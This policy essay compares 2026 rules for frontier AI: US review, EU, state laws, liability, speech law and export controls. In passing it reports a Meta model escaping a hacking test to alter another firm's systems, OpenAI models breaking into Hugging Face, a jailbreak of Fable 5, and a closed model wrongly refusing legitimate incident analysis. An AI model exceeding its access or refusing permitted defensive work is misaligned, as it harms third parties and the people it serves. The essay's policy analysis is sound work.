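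Governments can also punish companies that refuse to comply, though the penalties vary widely. The European Union (EU) can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, while the maximum under California's frontier law is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). At that rate, the maximum EU fine for Anthropic would be nearly $2 billion, and California's maximum for one violation would equal about eight minutes of revenue.

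### The American review of June 2026

The American government has so far relied on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other required permission to release a model (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), though Congress could still create such a requirement.

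A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is enough for hacking tests like those of Britain's AISI, which mostly take hours or days of computing. It would probably be too short for a laboratory trial of whether a model's advice helps novices with biology. But the order's threshold concerns only hacking, so a model excellent at biology but poor at hacking wouldn't reach it.

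Some federal testing began before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with the American testing centre, now called CAISI, since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026 (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). In June the White House was publicly pressing Meta to sign one too (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

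Officials finished the framework for the new review by their August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know its contents only through people who attended the briefings. They say in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access for employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the limit on employees' access as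 applying to the developer's own staff. If so, the review could keep a lab from using its new model internally for up to a month.

A company that stays out faces no penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that it might still lose government contracts or early access to other companies' models. The government had also shown in June that it was willing to cut off foreign users of an Anthropic model, and competitors that saw this may not feel free to decline.

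Nolan found critics on several sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook can't protect the public if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. That doesn't justify hiding which companies the rules cover, what they must do or how they can appeal.

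On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a further voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of each model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Sacks, the president's AI adviser, presented it as companies accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside auditor could make a real difference, but the accord does not legally require companies to hire one or act on its findings.

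### The exemption for open models

The federal framework excludes open models. Axios reports that it also explicitly states that it does not restrict them after release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models.

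During a hacking test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. A closed model as capable as 1.2 could qualify for review, but 1.2 itself would not. This is odd because nobody can take back weights once they are public. A developer could therefore avoid review by publishing its model's weights.

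Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so governments should test it without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it. MacCarthy gives a less convincing answer to the objection that removable safeguards make testing pointless. He argues that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. But a closed lab can monitor fine-tuning on its own servers, and distillation produces a different and usually weaker model.

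The exemption may not help open-weight developers much either. Nolan reports that some of them fear customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Nolan also reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could volunteer for a review, which officials could at least allow.

### Europe's duties and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, the provider of a new model has had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it, the Act waives the first two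 requirements but keeps the copyright policy and the summary compulsory.

The waiver doesn't apply if the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is unusually capable. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to both hosted and published models. The provider doesn't need permission to release either kind. The Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw a model, but that would be too late to stop published weights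 from spreading.

At six operations per weight for each token of text, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens crosses the threshold when

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁰,

or about 83 billion, of its weights take part in processing each token. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights at a time and may stay below this, as DeepSeek-V3 did by DeepSeek's figures. The threshold also catches less each year as training gets cheaper, so the Commission will have to rely more on designating individual models.

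Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence isn't open-source if it restricts use to research or requires companies above a certain size to get a separate commercial licence. Meta's Llama licence therefore doesn't qualify, and Amazon's terms for Ergo probably don't either. The European definition slightly discourages a useful safety measure, because Amazon could use its separate agreement with large hosts to make them check their customers. Failing to qualify would matter little to Amazon, because it can easily afford the documentation and would lose the exemption anyway if Ergo crossed the threshold.

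The guidelines also determine when a modifier takes on a provider's duties. As a rule, this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training:

compute for the modification ÷ compute for the original training > 1/3.

For a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations, the rule would cover only modifiers who use more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning a model with 1.1 trillion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹, roughly 1,700 times less. The rule sensibly exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but it also exempts anyone who removes a model's refusals, which takes even less computing. A test of what the change did to the model would be harder to administer, but it would catch modifiers who make a model more dangerous.

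A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers of the largest models can meet their duties. Companies that sign it must secure a model's weights until they publish or delete them, unless the model is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption is based on marginal risk, which makes sense for theft because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one.

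### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

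New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office to oversee developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amodei wrote in June that Illinois had also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which Anthropic supported.

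Neither California nor New York exempts open-weight developers. California treats giving someone a model to copy or modify as a release, so publishing weights brings the same duties as opening an API. But the law counts only the computing power a developer used itself, so it leaves out nearly everyone who modifies someone else's model.

| Regime | Who falls under it | What the developer must do | If it publishes the weights |
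| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal review | Closed models that officials consider state-of-the-art and risky | Nothing, but it can offer up to 30 days' access | The review doesn't apply |
| EU, general-purpose models | Most large language models on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | No documentation duties if the licence qualifies |
| EU, systemic risk | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated ones | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, guard the weights | Same duties |
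| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mostly those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | Same duties |
| New York, from 2027 | Broadly the same large developers | Similar, with incidents reported in 72 hours | Same duties |

No regime in the table requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. The European and Californian rules would expose a company that tested badly or lied about its tests. But under California's law, a company that honestly published alarming results could still release the model unless its own safety framework ruled that out.

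### Proposals for a standards body and binding tests

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body in the summer of 2026. As Clark summarises the plan, the body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. It would develop tests, run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories, and help define which models count as frontier. Labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the government could make them compulsory.

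Brokers fund FINRA through fees and must join it to do business with the public. A similar AI body could pay salaries closer to the industry's and update its tests without waiting for Congress. It might also be too close to the companies that fund it, so federal oversight would matter. Hassabis's proposed order is sensible, since a compulsory test that measures the wrong thing would delay safe models and pass dangerous ones. But someone has to decide when the tests are good enough, and a lab that expects to fail has a reason to keep finding fault with them.

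Amodei wants governments to impose requirements sooner. In June he argued for mandatory tests, like those the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft, covering risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Aviation inspectors can use data from decades of crashes to decide what a wing must withstand. Nobody has comparable data on AI, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the detailed version of the June proposal, acknowledges that evaluating these models is a young discipline.

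Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further and sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside labs with employee-like access, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

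Most of these measures apply inside the company before release, so an open-weight developer could follow them about as easily as a closed lab. They would also address dangers that a release rule misses, such as an unreleased model escaping during testing or being stolen. Embedded evaluators seem especially useful because they could see results that a company might leave out of its report.

Building the tests and training people to run them is the hard part. In June, OpenAI published a proposal that includes "preemption", under which federal law would override state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the proposal for specifying preemption far more fully than its measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. Amodei opposes broad preemption. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas,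 which would preserve the Californian and New York laws if a weak federal one passed. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh notes, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### David Sacks's objections

In August Sacks wrote that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn reports that Sacks argued models would wait in long queues for approval and America would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Sacks also argued that rules only Anthropic could easily meet would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors, which he calls regulatory capture, and he repeated this charge against the November plan. He also sees a difference of principle, writing that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks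 thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

Whether queues form depends on how many models need review and how many people test them. If *λ* models arrive each year and each takes a team *T* days, the regulator needs at least

*λT* ÷ 365

teams. Forty models a year at 30 days each would need just over three, so four teams could keep up on average, though models that arrived together would still have to wait. A government could afford four teams, or forty. It would have more trouble if it set the threshold so low that hundreds of models needed review, or if it couldn't hire testers away from the labs. A legal deadline, after which the developer may go ahead, would also stop a slow office from turning a test into a ban.

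A month's delay has drawbacks, including for defenders. Under the American order, the 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so the people who maintain widely used software may have to wait too. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so a month is a substantial part of the time defenders have to prepare. Officials could avoid most of the loss by giving a few of those partners access during the review.

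Kahn replies that China already regulates some things, such as labels on AI-generated content, more strictly than America does. China also requires a security assessment before many chatbots can open to the public. But those rules are largely about controlling what people read, so they give little evidence of whether China would hold back a model that was good at hacking. Sacks is right that an American rule alone would not affect Chinese releases. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

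Amodei answered the concern about regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. But restaurants don't have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before they open, so AI could become concentrated with or without regulation. Sacks's worry is more convincing when the rules are secret. In August, a handful of large companies saw the federal framework while their smaller competitors could not, even though the system was voluntary.

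### Who could be liable after an attack?

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator checks its work. American courts would mostly ask whether the company took reasonable care and, if not, whether that failure caused the damage. After the attack on the water company, the developer could argue that the attacker's crime caused the damage. Courts often accept this defence, but less readily when the crime was foreseeable, and every open-weight developer knows that people remove refusals from models. Testing a hostile version before release would give the developer good evidence of care. Skipping the test because rivals skip it would weaken the developer's position, since a court can find a whole industry careless.

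Someone who removes a model's refusals and sells the result is easier to blame, because they created the danger deliberately. But they may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A victim would then seek compensation from companies that distributed the modified model. Many American states hold shops liable for selling defective products even if the shop was not careless, partly because customers can find the shop. A company that charges people to run a modified model might face similar claims. It could reply that software isn't a product, or that a model that does what its user asks isn't defective. The law on both points is unsettled. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse, which supports requiring them to take reasonable care.

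European law will soon become clearer, because new product liability rules will cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, and importers and some distributors can be liable when no manufacturer within the EU can be held responsible. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. This exemption covers a volunteer who shares a model, but not a company that builds the model into a product it sells. Only individuals can claim, so people made ill by contaminated water could sue, but the water company couldn't use these rules to recover its own losses.

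Liability works badly against developers with little money. If an attack would cause damage *D* with probability *p*, and the developer's assets are *A*, the most it can expect to lose is

*p* × min(*D*, *A*).

Suppose a release has a one-in-100 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A company rich enough to pay for all the damage has an expected loss of $10 million, so it would spend $1 million on a test that removed the danger. A start-up with $5 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $50,000 and it would not pay for the test. Compulsory insurance could give the start-up the same incentive as the rich company, but insurers would need better estimates of the chance of damage than anyone has.

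Amodei wants courts to keep dividing responsibility by fault, and doesn't want compliance with an AI law to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. A regulation is still useful in court, because a company that broke it would struggle to claim it had been careful.

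### Could American speech law block a licence?

A law requiring government permission to publish weights might violate the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that block publication before a court has found it unlawful. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a licence to publish the source code of encryption software, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but allowed a ban on distributing it because of what the program did.

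Weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a chatbot's output is poorly described as a message from one human to another, but that some laws on weights and outputs could still be unconstitutional.

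Rozenshtein's description of what weights do is convincing, since nobody can read a trillion numbers to learn what the developer thinks. But it may not be enough for a licensing requirement to survive a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

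The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly and, to ban a film, must go to court and prove that the ban is justified. The court must then rule promptly. A 30-day limit on reviewing a model would fit these requirements well, but a classified threshold would not, because a developer can't contest a standard it isn't allowed to read. To license weights, a government would therefore need public criteria, even if it kept the test questions secret and showed them only to a judge. A requirement to test a model and report the results is easier to defend because the developer can still publish, but companies might challenge it as compelled speech.

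### Do release rules weigh more on open developers?

Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan that they fear safety frameworks will entrench closed models. Their reasons for concern are legal as well as commercial. A closed lab can meet a duty to reduce risk by adding filters after release, but an open-weight developer has to meet it entirely beforehand, with safeguards that users can remove. A law that required continuous monitoring or the ability to shut down every copy would in practice make publishing weights illegal. California's legislators recognised this in SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, and limited developers' shutdown duty to copies they controlled.

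Other duties are lighter for open-weight developers. They don't have to guard weights after publishing them. They also have fewer incidents to report, because they seldom learn how people use their models. A closed lab with good monitoring will discover more misuse, so it may look more dangerous.

Most open developers fall below the thresholds. The training run for EleutherAI's filtered model, for example, was more than 400 times below the European threshold and 4,000 times below the Californian one. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes a published model is also exempt. But these exemptions depend on computing power and revenue, not on what a model can do. The federal review does measure ability, though it excludes open models. No regime yet applies a public threshold of dangerous ability to open and closed models alike.

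A capability threshold would fit the danger better, but it would exempt fewer developers over time. If regulators fixed it at the hacking ability of today's best closed models, leading open-weight models would probably reach it within months, and small companies' models might within a few years. Raising the threshold whenever someone publishes a stronger model would keep small developers exempt, but it has the same weakness as judging releases by marginal risk alone. It would be better to keep the threshold fixed for abilities that could cause mass casualties and let it rise for ordinary hacking, where patches gradually reduce the harm old models can do.

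Even then, some models could be sold through a monitored API but not published. This would disadvantage open-weight developers, as well as the researchers and small companies that would have downloaded the model. The disadvantage reflects the greater danger of publishing, but lawmakers can keep it no larger than that danger warrants. They could let open-weight developers meet the duty to reduce risk with the results of a hostile test instead of monitoring, and pay a government institute to run the test for those that can't afford it.

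## What can one country do about developers and users beyond its borders?

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, no American law required it to test the model first, and people around the world could download them. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or bank accounts there.

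A government has more power over what crosses its border than over developers and users abroad. It can restrict which chips its companies sell abroad, which foreigners its labs serve and which foreign models its businesses use. The American government tried or considered all three in 2026, and in October China proposed export controls of its own.

### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The rules apply to Nvidia and other chipmakers, their dealers, and many foreign manufacturers that use American technology. They mainly slow independent rebuilding, because a developer without enough chips has to train a smaller model or take longer. They also hinder distillation somewhat, because a copier still needs chips to train on the answers it collects. They do almost nothing to stop people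 misusing published weights, since a criminal gang outside China can rent the 16 or so H100s needed to run a trillion-weight model.

Chinese developers have found ways around the controls. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to fall just within the 2022 limits. Officials banned the chip a year later, but DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base of its R1 model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's newer GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot would have needed a licence to buy such servers. The legality of renting the chips in a third country was less clear until the American rule on overseas data centres in November.

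In the July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei calls chip controls the most direct way to stop authoritarian governments from building stronger models than America's. He adds that they indirectly reduce misuse by slowing developers whom American law can't reach. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) reply in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, perhaps because scarcity forced Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. They also report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

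The OpenRouter figure is weak evidence about the gap, because its users can easily switch to a cheaper model that is slightly worse. The measured lags are more relevant. Epoch AI found that the general lag had grown slightly by 2026, while AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. Neither finding shows how far behind Chinese developers would have been with unlimited chips. But the point about giving models away has some merit, because a company that lacks the chips to serve its customers has a reason to publish the weights and let customers find their own chips.

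More direct evidence came in late November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with Moonshot who said the company expected to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, that month but delayed it. One source blamed the delay partly on American labs' defences against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

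A rough calculation suggests how much a slower schedule would matter. Suppose a developer releases a model every *T* months, and each one is *L* months behind the closed leaders on the day it appears. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next release, so

average lag = *L* + *T*/2.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot published it. If later models are also two months behind when published, releasing one every year instead of every six months would raise the average lag from five months to eight. The lag would grow more if Moonshot's models also got weaker, and less if another developer published a good model between releases. Z.ai has already found a way to partly make up for smaller size. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights but, by Z.ai's account, performs like models with two or three trillion.

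Three more months would be useful for patching software but not enough to develop a vaccine. The controls also have a serious drawback, because they slow a Chinese hospital's AI project along with a model that can attack power grids. And they don't stop American and European open-weight developers from publishing whatever they like.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. It was the first time the United States had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

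According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. An email address, a payment card and an internet address don't show whether a user in Ohio is an American or a student on a visa. If Anthropic had already checked everyone's passport, it could have kept serving Americans, but millions of ordinary customers would have had to hand over identity documents.

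The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer than those American organisations, even though the model was meant to help defenders.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks called the result a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow trick that had exposed minor flaws the government already knew about.

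Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration attack. These included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the Commerce Department could not restrict by sending an order to an American company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order mostly denied foreigners help they could get elsewhere. The order did lead Anthropic to train a better filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government might have obtained the same filter by ordering Anthropic to fix its safeguards by a deadline, without restricting access by nationality.

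The order helped rivals advertise their models. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promoted it with a promise of borderless access. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser also count an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government among the responses. Large models take too long to train for the order to have produced GLM-5.2, but it gave foreign customers a new reason to choose that model. Graylin and Rosenwasser have not measured how many switched. Any who did moved from a service that Anthropic could monitor for attacks to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

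### Is using a hosted model an "export"?

American export law clearly covers sending controlled technology abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also send a company a letter requiring a licence immediately, without the usual public consultation, as it did in June. The law is unsettled on whether someone who types a request and reads the answer has received the model's technology.

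Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it doubtful that access to a model counts as an export. A user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source code. That exclusion undermines an argument the government might make, that customers receive the technology because they could use a model's answers to copy it, which is called distillation.

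Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer explaining how to build an attack might count as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items. This would support a ban on dangerous answers, but it is a weaker basis for banning every answer, since most of Fable 5's users wanted help with something else and the June letter named the models rather than any kind of answer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House presumably thought existing law didn't do so.

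A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the point. Until a court or Congress settles it, foreign customers have to plan for the possibility of another letter.

### Why export law stops at publication

Weights fit the definition of technology much better, because whoever has the file can run the model. In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list, but it exempted weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

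The exemption follows from a general principle that the export regulations stop applying to technology and software once someone has "published" them, meaning made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. A textbook on rocket engines is exempt for the same reason. The principle protects free speech and academic exchange. Requiring a licence to send a file to Brazil would also be pointless when anyone in Brazil can download it.

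Under this principle, if the government restored controls on weights, a lab would need a licence to give a dangerous model to one foreign hospital but could avoid that requirement by publishing the model for anyone to download. More cautious developers might therefore be worse off. If a developer gives the weights only to researchers it has vetted and forbids sharing, the model is arguably unpublished, so export law still applies.

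American export controls generally exempt published files, but the government can make exceptions. Since 2020, files that let a machine produce a gun have remained controlled even when someone posts them online. Officials could write a similar exception for weights above some level of danger, though it would face the First Amendment objections that apply to any licence to publish. It would have to take effect before the developer put the file online, and it would still bind only people under American jurisdiction. Moonshot, for example, can upload its weights from Beijing to a Chinese site without exporting anything from America. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. An earlier Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers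 to check every downloader while doing little about misuse at home.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese model makers, and other officials discussed ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists emergency powers, a ban on government use, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and disclosure requirements. Lawfare mentions another idea, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

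| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on commercial use | American businesses | Lawful use, and some of the developer's income |
| Listing the developer for export control | Companies that supply it | Its next training run |
| Ban on government use | Federal agencies and perhaps contractors | Very little misuse by outsiders |
| Liability for hosting | American cloud companies and sharing sites | Downloads and rented use, until people move elsewhere |

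The officials' main justification was that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Fable 5 was on sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days to copy it before launching Kimi K3. Moonshot might have used some of Fable 5's answers late in training, but it is very unlikely to have built the model on them.

Just Security proposes sending complaints about copying to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that can block imports that infringe intellectual property. But in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the Commission's power covers physical goods, not data sent over the internet, so it may be unable to stop a download.

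A ban under emergency powers would also have legal problems. The main statute for such bans exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. Congress later passed a law aimed specifically at TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A lasting ban on Chinese models would probably need a similar law.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what people can sell to a listed company, such as chips, but not what they can get from it, such as a model it has published for download. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025. It still released GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face, an American company, used that model to defend itself in July. Some reports misdescribe the effect of a listing. For example, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) states that listing a Chinese lab would effectively block American access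 to its technology.

The administration has been reluctant to use the list against other leading labs. By June a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had delayed the move to avoid friction with Beijing. By late November, The Business Times and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributed the pressure on Chinese developers to the new chip rule and the labs' own defences, rather than to a ban on using their models.

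Several members of Congress have proposed bans on government use of some foreign AI. The best known, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would generally bar federal agencies from using AI made by companies in China and a few other countries. Any such bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. There are reasonable grounds for a ban, since a foreign model might contain hidden behaviour or send government data abroad. It would protect the government as a customer, but it would not stop a criminal from using the same model.

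### Would a ban stop malicious users?

Amodei objects to a ban on business use because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is almost certainly right for deliberate attacks. An extortion gang abroad has no reason to obey an American rule about software procurement, and someone in America planning to break into a water company has already decided to commit a more serious crime. Amodei also acknowledges that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which makes his argument more credible because he heads one of them.

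The argument doesn't cover every kind of harm, though. A legitimate business can cause an accident by giving a badly safeguarded model control over its accounts or machinery. MacCarthy points out that even everyday use of open-weight models poses foreseeable risks. A ban would prevent some such accidents, but so would a safety standard that also applied to American models.

The objection is also weaker against a ban that covers hosts, because such a ban would hinder criminals who can't run a very large model themselves. Hugging Face and the largest cloud companies are American and serve customers worldwide, so an order to them would affect foreign users too. Losing American customers would also leave a Chinese developer with less money for its next model, though the developer would still have its home market and most of the world.

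Meanwhile, a ban on business use would deprive defenders of a useful tool. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with an American closed model, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as a hacking attempt and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to investigate. A ban would have prevented this while leaving GLM-5.2 available to attackers.

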